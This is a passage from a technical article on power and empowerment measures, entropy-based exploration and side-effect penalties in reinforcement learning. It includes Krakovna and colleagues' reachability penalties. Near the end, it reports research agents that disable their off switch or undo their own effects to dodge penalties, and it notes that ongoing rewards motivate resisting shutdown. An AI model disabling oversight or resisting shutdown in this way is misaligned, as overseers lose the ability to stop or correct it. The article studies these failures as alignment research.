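Room A overtakes room B when $\zeta$ is about 1.82. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be above 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. The two tosses have four possible outcomes in total, each with a probability of 1/2 if the agent chooses that toss. At $\zeta = 1$ both choices give a sum of 2, but at $\zeta = 2$ the coin tosses give 1 while the certain outcomes still give 2.

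$V$ differs from the reach probability, which assumes the best possible policy, because Heitzig and Potham use a model of how people actually behave, including their habits and mistakes. In this model, people also plan as if the AI system might take the worst action it has not ruled out, as in the games against an opponent. This gives the system a reason to commit to avoiding harmful actions, because people can then plan better. The power score itself, however, is based on what the system is actually expected to do.

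The successor paper of August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the same form from axioms. It replaces $V$ with a goal-attainment capability $C$, which also falls with delay:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\, E[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It is zero if the process ends outside the goal. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a goal the agent is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. Delay and unreliability therefore reduce power in the same way. The axioms for $C$ allow other formulas, and the paper chooses the simplest one, a choice it calls pragmatic.

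The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive. Under one, moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each goal's contribution must rise faster than its capability. Under another, delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Together, these axioms allow only contributions of the form $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta > 1$. The logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across unrelated situations. A person with two separate copies of room A can bring about four combinations and so has 2 bits of power.

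The axioms do not fix $\zeta$. The paper recommends 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, and a person at the mercy of a fair $k$-way wheel has $(1 - \zeta)\log_2 k$. At $\zeta = 2$ these are equal and opposite, as with +3.32 bits for ten certain levers and −3.32 for room C. (The paper normally counts the person's present state as a goal already attained, which keeps power from going below zero. These figures leave that goal out, as the paper does in its one-choice examples.)

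Because of this symmetry, the measure can give slightly more power to a person who can influence nothing than to one who has some control. A person with no choice and one certain outcome scores 0 bits. A person with two levers that each hit their target 70% of the time, and otherwise produce the other outcome, scores $\log_2(2 \times 0.49) = -0.03$ bits. Empowerment and average value both rank the person with the levers higher, empowerment by 0.12 bits to 0 and average value by 0.567 to 0.5. Some case like this exists for every $\zeta$ above 1. The score evidently mixes control with the predictability that Bervoets measures.

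The paper also compares its measure with empowerment for a single choice by a fully rational person, with each outcome as a goal. In this case, power at $\zeta = 1$ is never less than empowerment. Room B has 1.26 bits of power and 0.66 bits of empowerment, while the two are equal in rooms A and C. For higher values of $\zeta$, power is never less than a version of empowerment that subtracts $\zeta - 1$ times the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. At $\zeta = 2$, that version is $0.66 - 0.92 = -0.26$ bits for room B.

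Because the measure gives weight to reliability, more options can also make a person less powerful. Suppose a person chooses among $k$ actions and picks the intended one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where $\beta$ measures how careful they are. Their power is greatest with a menu of $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19 items, which gives 2.4 bits. A menu of five gives 1.8 bits, but a menu of 100 gives only 1.5 because the person would often pick the wrong item.

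Reliability can also justify a delay. In another of the paper's examples, a person tells an AI system to do A or B and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the person's capability for each goal is 0.891 if the system obeys at once. If the system asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers conflict, capability rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces capability by more than preventing the remaining mistakes could raise it.

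In the only experiment so far, a small one, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot on a grid where a locked door kept a human from part of the space. The robot's reward depended only on the human's power, with $\zeta = 2$ and every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce useful help without the robot knowing the human's goal. It provides little evidence about the weight on reliability, since opening a door would also raise a plain count of reachable cells. The successor paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

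### What empowerment guarantees about later rewards

Room B is behind room A on empowerment but ahead on average value, so more information doesn't always mean more reward. The lower bound that Ji and colleagues proved in October 2026 shows how much reward a given amount of information does guarantee. Suppose an agent has a set of skills, such as levers to pull. It then learns the reward of every state and picks the skill that suits those rewards best. The rewards are independent and normally distributed around zero. Let $J$ be the average reward from the best skill, and $I$ the mutual information between skill and later state. Then:

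$$J \ge \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.805$$

The formula measures $I$ in natural units. In bits, each bit guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34.

The proof uses the fact that the best skill is at least as good as the better of two alternatives, using a particular skill or picking one at random. Since rewards average zero, the better alternative is worth half the average gap between the two. That gap grows as the particular skill's outcome probabilities get further from the average over all skills. The proof also shows that skills can carry much information only if their outcome probabilities are far from that average.

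The guarantee is loose. Ji and colleagues found that it tightens as the agent's control improves and loosens as the number of targets grows. With their choice of rewards, the true average is 2.3 times the guaranteed average when the agent can reach two targets with certainty, and 4.3 times when it can reach ten.

Ji and colleagues also give two examples to show that, despite the guarantee, more empowerment does not always mean a better average reward. Example X has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. Example Y has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. These examples match rooms A and B, except that the skills in Y reach their own targets 76.7% of the time instead of 80%. X has 1 bit of empowerment and Y has 0.57, yet they report that Y gives the better average reward.

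That reversal appears to come from the reward scale. Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward to the number of targets, which is 2 in X and 3 in Y. The rewards in Y are therefore more spread out, which favours any agent that can choose among them. Using a variance of 1 in both examples separates this effect from that of the skills.

The best of two such rewards averages 0.564, and the best of three averages 0.846. In X the agent gets 0.564. In Y, a skill reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. This is equivalent to reaching the target with probability 23/30 − 7/60 = 0.65 and otherwise picking one of the three at random, which earns nothing on average. The agent therefore gets $0.65 \times 0.846 = 0.550$.

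| | Example X | Example Y |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Average reward, variance equal to number of targets | 0.798 | 0.953 |
| Average reward, equal variance of 1 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With equal variance, X is slightly ahead on reward as well as on information. We calculated this comparison ourselves, and it does not appear in the paper.

Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that splitting a state would make no difference, but the third target in Y is an additional outcome, not a finer division of the two in X. The paper also introduces X and Y as two starting states in one world. In a single world with their uniform baseline, every target would have the same variance, and X would be ahead of Y whatever that variance was.

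Their general conclusion still holds, because rooms A and B demonstrate it without any change of scale. With normal rewards of variance 1, room A gives 0.564 and room B gives $0.7 \times 0.846 = 0.592$, although room B has only two-thirds as much empowerment. For any rewards spread symmetrically around their average, three unreliable levers beat two certain ones if they hit more than 7/9 (77.8%) of the time. Room B is just above this threshold and Y is just below it.

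## Exploring to cover as many states as possible

An agent standing still in the middle of a grid has high empowerment because it could go almost anywhere. Sometimes a designer wants the agent to actually visit all those places, for instance to gather data about a building before anyone gives it a task. One possible objective is to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible across states.

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

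$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(S_t = s)$$

State entropy is the entropy of these shares. If the agent can reach $N$ states, its state entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it equals $\log_2 N$ only when the agent spends equal time in each state. In the 5 by 5 grid, the maximum is $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits. The maximum is therefore an option count on a logarithmic scale, but the score depends on what the agent does, so an agent that never leaves the centre scores zero.

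In some environments, the agent cannot reach the upper limit on entropy. In the earlier example of a hall with three side rooms, the agent must move at every step, so in the long run it spends half its time in the hall. At best, it splits the other half evenly, with a sixth in each room, which gives an entropy of 1.79 bits instead of $\log_2 4 = 2$. If the agent may stay put, it can reach 2 bits.

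### Rewarding the least visited states

The method that most later work builds on comes from Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. It turns the problem into a series of ordinary reward-seeking problems:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
3. Give each state a reward of about $-\log d(s)$, so that rarely visited states pay more.
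4. Find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
5. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight $\eta$, multiply the weights of the older policies by $1-\eta$, and go back to step 2.

To run the mixture, the agent draws one of its policies at the start and follows it throughout. The reward in step 3 is the slope of the entropy, meaning how fast entropy rises as a state gets more visits. (The exact slope is $-\log d(s) - 1$, but subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which policy is best.)

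Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms and stays there, and the current mixture puts it in the left room 80% of the time. The right room gives more reward, so step 4 returns the policy "always go right". With $\eta = 0.1$, the left room's share falls to 72%, then 65%, 58%, 52% and 47%. The left room then gives the higher reward, so its share rises again. The mixture stays near one half from then on, although every policy added to it goes to only one room. A smaller $\eta$ would bring it closer to one half but take more rounds.

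The method mixes whole policies instead of averaging their action probabilities. Averaging can make visits less even, as Hazan and colleagues show with a small branching tree. In one such tree, the agent goes up or down twice, and up-then-down ends in the same middle place as down-then-up. One policy goes up first with probability 2/3, then tosses a fair coin if it went up and always goes down if it didn't. It ends in each of the three places a third of the time, and so does its mirror image, which swaps up and down. But an agent that averages the two policies' probabilities at every fork reaches the middle place only a quarter of the time.

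On the 25-cell grid, the method is guaranteed to get within 0.14 bits of the best possible entropy, but only after about 5.8 million rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and it is large mostly because of the logarithm, whose slope becomes infinite as a state's share approaches zero. For smoother objectives, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states.

### Exploring without trial runs

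Step 2 is slow because the agent has to try out each new mixture to see which states it reaches. The reward depends on the visits, the visits depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the reward. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) solve for all three at once with a method called EVE.

EVE evens out visits across state-action pairs, so the entropy it maximizes can be at most the logarithm of the number of pairs. It also uses long-run averages instead of discounted visits, since Adamczyk and colleagues argue that an explorer should not neglect states just because they lie beyond a discount factor's horizon.

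The calculation starts from a reference policy, such as choosing actions at random, and charges the agent for departing from it. Each pair $x$ gets a score $u(x)$. In the simplest case, the scores satisfy

$$u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,u(y)}{\sum_w P(x \mid w)/u(w)}}$$

where $P$ gives the chances of moving from one pair to the next under the reference policy. The numerator looks forward, and is large if $x$ leads to pairs with high scores. The denominator looks back, and is small if few pairs lead to $x$. EVE applies this formula repeatedly until the scores settle, then raises the probability of actions with high scores. The new policy becomes the reference policy, and the process repeats until the two are the same and the charge disappears. All of this needs only a map of which pairs lead where.

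Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on CliffWorld, a grid in which stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. Over five initializations, EVE came close to the ceiling and got there faster than the 2018 method and several others that rely on trial runs. They plot these results as curves but give no table of final values. One small grid is limited evidence. EVE also requires a complete map, actions whose results are certain, and a world where the agent can always get back to where it was, which excludes the corridor with self-locking doors.

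### Visited once or visited evenly

Coverage is the share of states that the agent has visited at least once. It is closer to a plain option count than entropy is, and the two can disagree. Even among plans with full coverage, there are several ways to judge which is the most even. Consider three ways of dividing time among four rooms:

| Shares of time | Coverage | Entropy (bits) | Sum of log₂ shares | Smallest share |
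|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% | 100% | 1.65 | −11.4 | 1% |
| 31%, 31%, 31%, 7% | 100% | 1.84 | −8.9 | 7% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 100% | 1.36 | −10.5 | 10% |

Higher is better in every column. The last plan scores lowest on entropy because the agent spends so long in one room. It scores highest on the smallest share because it doesn't badly neglect any room, and it falls in between on the sum of logarithms. Entropy imposes only a small penalty for the room that gets 1% of the time, because a rare state contributes little to an average over visits.

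*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) places the last two columns at the ends of a single scale. Its objectives reward the agent with $(\mu/d)^\rho$ for visiting a state-action pair, where $d$ is the pair's current share of visits and $\mu$ is its importance weight. With equal weights, $\rho = 1$ corresponds to the sum of logarithms. As $\rho$ grows, the rarest pairs dominate, and in the limit only the worst-covered pair counts. Ordinary state entropy is not on this scale, but the 2018 paper had already suggested the $\rho = 1$ objective as a more aggressive alternative to it.

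At $\rho = 2$, the weights can also be chosen to minimize the average error in the agent's estimates of where its actions lead, rather than to make its visits even. These weights send the agent more often to pairs with unpredictable results. Gu and colleagues prove that their algorithm shrinks the gap to the best score at a rate of about $t^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes roughly eight times as many steps. The work is purely theoretical, and the algorithm as stated assumes the transition probabilities are known.

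Experiments in *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) show how far coverage and entropy can diverge. SUN repeatedly picks a goal and heads for it, rather than maximizing entropy directly. It scores each candidate goal by how quickly and reliably the agent can get there, divided by how often the agent has been there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cell that the agent is certain to reach in 10 steps and has visited four times scores $0.99^{10}/4 = 0.23$. A cell that it is certain to reach in 100 steps and has visited once scores 0.37, so the agent heads for the more distant cell. A goal that the agent cannot reach scores zero, however novel it is.

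In three grid worlds, every method eventually visited every reachable cell, so coverage did not distinguish them, but SUN had the highest entropy. The table gives results for the grids and a range of simulated control tasks, with 20 runs per task. Coverage and entropy both run from 0 to 1, and each figure is an average over all of training, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Method | Coverage | Entropy |
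|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

AdaGoal and DISCOVER are earlier methods that also choose goals for the agent. Random actions do much worse on coverage than on entropy, partly because entropy is logarithmic. In a space of 2,500 cells, an agent that split its time evenly among 40% of them and never visited the rest would still have 88% of the maximum entropy. Coverage accounts for the unvisited cells, but not for how evenly the agent visits the others.

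In one task, swinging up a pendulum, SUN's entropy fell during training because the agent visited the state space less evenly as it covered more of it. To reach the rarest positions, it had to build up momentum by repeatedly passing through the common ones.

### Why state entropy rewards noise

State entropy is mutual information, $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, without the second term, which is the uncertainty that remains after we know what the agent chose. The roulette wheel in room C therefore has the highest possible state entropy, 3.32 bits, even though its user has no influence over the outcome. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that sits in front of a television showing random pictures. Adamczyk and colleagues state that EVE is not well suited to such problems. Dropping the second term makes no difference if every action has one certain result and $A$ includes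 everything the agent chose.

The problem with dropping it is clearest in a three-state example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026). The agent starts in one state and can move to either of two others, where it stays forever. It is in one of two possible worlds but does not know which. The action TEST leads to the first end state in one world and to the second in the other, so the agent learns which world it is in. The action RANDOM leads to either end state with equal probability in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing about which world it is in.

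Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses TEST. It spends a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time in the starting state, $\gamma(1+p)/2$ in the end state that TEST leads to, and $\gamma(1-p)/2$ in the other. If $h(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, the state entropy is

$$H = h(\gamma) + \gamma\, h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)$$

The formula is the same in both worlds. A coin's entropy is greatest when the coin is fair, so $H$ is greatest at $p = 0$, whatever the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

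| Probability of choosing TEST | State entropy (bits) | Chance of naming the right world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 100% |

Every policy that maximizes state entropy takes the fair draw, and afterwards the agent can only guess which world it is in. Taking the fair draw doesn't let the agent see more states, since each run visits the starting state and one end state whichever action it takes. The visits are spread evenly only when averaged over many runs.

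Averaging over the two worlds before computing the entropy would make TEST look like a fair draw too, because it leads to each end state in one of the worlds. All policies would then tie, so the agent would still have no reason to prefer TEST.

Viteri and colleagues limit their result to the policy the agent finally follows. A learning algorithm that restarts many times may well try TEST during training and discover the answer.

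Restoring the second term removes the reward for noise, but it does not make the agent curious. In another example, a machine can either tell the agent whether an alarm will ever ring and then switch off its display, or keep the display on without giving the answer. An agent that maximizes empowerment always keeps the display on, because its button presses partly determine what the display shows. An agent rewarded for expected information gain, meaning how much it expects its beliefs about the world to change, chooses TEST in the three-state example. It also asks about the alarm, provided that later rewards are discounted.

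### Keeping many futures open

A related idea is to seek states from which many different futures could unfold, instead of evening out visits. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version of it based on physics. They take all the paths that a system might follow over the next $\tau$ seconds from its present state $x$ and calculate their entropy:

$$S_c(x,\tau) = -k_B \sum_{\text{paths}} P(\text{path} \mid x)\, \ln P(\text{path} \mid x)$$

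Here $k_B$ is a physical constant, and for continuous motion the sum becomes an integral. A simulated force pushes the system in the direction that increases $S_c$ fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's best-known demonstration is a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acts only on the cart, yet the cart swings the pole up and balances it. They explain that an upright pole can fall to any other angle with little effort, while a hanging pole needs energy to reach other angles. This works only if the force is strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon is longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. In other simulations, a particle moved to the middle of its box, and a disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube to free a third disc. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the system works out its own objective without anyone having to specify a goal.

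The paths in these simulations, however, differ because random jolts, like those of heat, push the system around, not because an agent chooses among them. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, each state leads to exactly one path, so the entropy is zero and the force vanishes. Empowerment can still differ between good and bad positions in such a world.

The physicist Bert Kappen raised a more damaging objection in a 2013 comment on the paper. If each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

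$$H(\text{path}) = \sum_t E\big[H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)\big]$$

If the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy, so all starting states have the same path entropy and there is no force. A wall can still change the path entropy of nearby states, because it rules out some of the steps near it. This would more easily explain why the particle moves to the middle of its box than why the pole balances.

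Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that animals often don't behave this way. An ape offered a choice between a grape and a cucumber takes the grape instead of waiting to keep both options open.

The maximum occupancy principle, which Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues set out in 2024, gives the agent's own choices a larger role. At each step the agent earns the entropy of its choice of action, plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the state that follows. With $\beta = 0$, the value of a state satisfies

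$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\big(\gamma\, E[V(s')]\big)$$

When outcomes are deterministic, the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting, $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of action sequences available from $s$. In the 5 by 5 grid, that number is the same in every cell, so the agent doesn't prefer the centre to a corner. It does avoid death, a state with only one action. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value, so it acts at random when all actions are equally safe and becomes more predictable in danger. If one action has a value of 5 and the other means death, it takes the first 99.3% of the time.

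If $\beta$ is above zero, the agent again benefits from noisy actions. Viteri and colleagues let an agent choose between reading a hidden bit, which has one certain result, and a noisy action with two equally likely results. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the three possible paths equal probability, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* extends the principle to worlds that the agent cannot fully observe, and uses $\beta = 0$ in its simulations. The agent's state now includes its beliefs, which are probabilities for whatever is hidden. In the test, an agent lives on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores up to 15, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source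 has food only by standing on it.

The maximum occupancy agent moved back and forth between the two food sources. With more than about 15 units of energy it wandered widely, and with less it headed for food. The paper compares it with active inference, in which an agent seeks states that it prefers in advance and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The active inference agent stayed near one source. When the two agents' actions were about equally random and they survived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent crossed between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

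An agent that maximized empowerment also stayed near one source. However, its horizon was five steps and the sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one source could not take the other into account. The paper did not test a ten-step horizon because it required too much computation, so the result may reflect the short horizon more than the difference between the two principles.

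## Penalizing a robot for making states harder to reach

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on how soon the box arrives, the robot will take that path and break the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need another for everything else in the room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single general penalty for making states harder to reach. Unlike exploration methods and empowerment, which give an agent something to pursue, this use of reachability only limits an agent that already has a task.

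At each step, the robot receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state departs from a comparison state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on irreversible steps would rule out making an omelette, whereas a robot that merely pays for such steps will break eggs if the omelette is worth enough, and still walk around the vase.

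### From reachability to a penalty

The discounted reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that the robot is certain to reach in three steps has a reachability of 0.73, and one it can never reach has zero. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the reach probability with unlimited time.

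One could simply charge the robot $1 - R(s;s')$, the difficulty of getting back to the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. It hits its maximum after any irreversible step, so a robot that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

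Take a world with four states. The robot is on the left or right of the room, and the vase is intact or broken. The robot can cross carefully or carelessly. Both take one step, but careful crossing costs a little reward and careless crossing breaks the vase for good. The comparison state has the robot on the left and the vase intact. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From the comparison state | After crossing carefully | After crossing carelessly |
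|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

After a careless crossing, the reachability of two states has fallen by 1 and 0.9. The other two have become easier to reach, but gains don't count, so the penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475. After a careful crossing, the losses are 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is 0.5 after the careless crossing and zero after the careful one.

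The formula compares reachability state by state because a total could conceal losses. If the robot destroys one object and puts another in its place, it may lose access to some states and gain access to equally many. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing reduced empowerment could leave such a swap unpenalized.

The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room has many vases, states differ only in which vases are broken, and $\gamma = 1$. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, and the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. Each vase therefore adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty would give a robot whose task required breaking several vases little reason to spare the rest. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each broken vase would add 1 bit.

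### What to compare with

The simplest comparison state is the starting state. This works if the robot is the only thing that changes the room. But in a grid world called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. All states with uneaten sushi become unreachable, and the robot is penalized for this unless it pushes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour interference.

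We can instead compare the current state with the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The customer would eat the sushi anyway, so the robot gets no penalty. But in another grid world, a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the robot removes it, and the robot earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot can be penalized for keeping it intact. In the four-state world, let the comparison state be "left, broken". A robot on the left with an intact vase gets a penalty of $(1 - 0.81)/4 = 0.0475$ at every step, because it is two steps away from the comparison state. In the belt world, the robot can avoid this kind of penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

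Stepwise inaction compares the current state with the one that would exist if the robot had taken all its earlier actions but not its latest one. Once the robot has taken the vase off the belt, the comparison state also includes an intact vase, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. But a robot that drops a vase from a tall building might receive no penalty, because by the time the vase lands, the comparison state also includes its fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from both states if the robot did nothing more, and compare the two futures.

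They tested these choices in the two conveyor-belt worlds and a third world, where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route leaves it movable. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on Sushi, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box. In the table, "pass" means the agent mostly behaved as intended, and "fail" means a score of about 0. The penalties count only losses, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 unless stated.

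| Comparison case | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Never acting | Unreachability | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Never acting | Relative reachability | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Never acting | Relative reachability, $\gamma = 1$ | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Not acting at this step | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
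| Not acting at this step | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability fails on the box because the robot ends up on the other side of it whichever way it pushes. The robot cannot get back to exactly where it was, so it receives the maximum penalty on both routes. For a similar reason, unreachability passes Sushi only by accident with the starting state as the baseline, since the robot cannot restore that state whatever it does. Relative reachability with $\gamma = 1$ avoids offsetting because the robot can reverse the removal of the vase and so receives no penalty for it.

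These results show each penalty at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each variant using the scores, which reflect what the designer really wants. A designer who could calculate such a score for a real task would need a general penalty much less.

### Lost options, gained options and values

The penalty can also count gains by averaging the absolute difference in reachability. Alexander Turner and co-authors' attainable utility preservation does this with the agent's ability to earn various rewards instead of its ability to reach states. In the four-state world, the penalty for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken is 0.0475 if only losses count, but 0.5225 if all change counts, because the two states with an intact vase become reachable. Penalizing all change can therefore discourage useful work.

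Penalizing an agent only for losing options can lead it to disable its off switch. In another grid world, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. When the penalty compared the agent's options with those it would have had if it had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. An agent that stays on can reach more states than it could if it were shut off, and a penalty on losses does not count that gain.

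Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If states with an intact vase count three times as much as the others, the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 0.475 to 0.71. If the other states count three times as much instead, the penalty is 0.24.

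Choosing the weights requires the value judgments that counting was supposed to avoid. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. In one example from the interview, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if somebody wanted that particular water. Krakovna still thought a separate penalty for impact might make the reward function easier to interpret. A post from the Future of Life Institute adds that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options at all.

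### Why it is hard to use outside a grid

The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. A room with 20 breakable vases has about a million states, even ignoring the robot's position, and about a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a sample of representative states instead. Their experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and their method of estimating reachability assumed that an action always has the same result in a given state.

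Doing nothing can also be a poor comparison. If a robot driving on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with a crash, so the robot isn't penalized for it. The comparison is meant to represent what happens by default, not what ought to happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes it as a reference for measuring impact rather than a standard for judging an agent's performance.

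Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise a further problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In a chaotic world, even an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. A heavy penalty would then stop the agent from doing anything, while a light one might not prevent real harm. The more accurately an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, the more prone it would be to this paralysis.

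### Keeping later tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because somebody may later want the robot to do something else in the same room, such as put flowers in the vase. The robot therefore earns an extra reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task. That task is to reach a goal state, and the paper makes every state equally likely to be the goal.

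By itself, this reward brings interference back, because the robot cannot do anything with sushi that a customer has eaten. The paper's remedy is an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task and then heads for the same future goal. The robot gets credit only when both have arrived. If the robot is $n$ steps from the goal $g$ and the reference agent is $n'$ steps away, the credit in a world without chance is

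$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = R(s';g) - \max\big(R(s';g) - R(s;g),\,0\big)$$

The first term depends only on the reference agent, so the robot cannot influence it. The second term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability. In the four-state world, the average credit is 0.9025 if the robot stays put and 0.4275 after it breaks the vase, which is again a difference of 0.475.

This approach also gives a formal test for interference: if the reward for the current task is zero, the agent should gain nothing by departing from the default behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method passes this test in worlds without chance. In worlds with chance, it is unclear which outcome to compare the agent's behaviour with. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot shouldn't stop the visitor from doing so, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself when the visitor would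 have left it standing. To follow both rules, it would have to know what the visitor was going to do this time. A simulator can replay the visitor's behaviour to find out, but this isn't possible in the real world.

In the Sushi world, the exact version of the method interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never when it was included. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, agents caused two side effects per episode if they had no extra reward or were rewarded for being able to return to the start, while the future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for the agent without an extra reward.

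The 2020 paper also withdrew the earlier recommendation of stepwise inaction. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Stepwise inaction penalizes the robot for this damage when it opens the door. After that, an open door is the default, so the robot has no reason to close it, though it would if the comparison were with never having acted. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a red light. Once the car is moving, hitting a pedestrian becomes the default.

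Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. To prevent harmful offsetting, Krakovna proposed rewarding the robot for every step at which the vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear end point, and that continuing rewards give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They regard the problem as unsolved.

### Successors up to 2026

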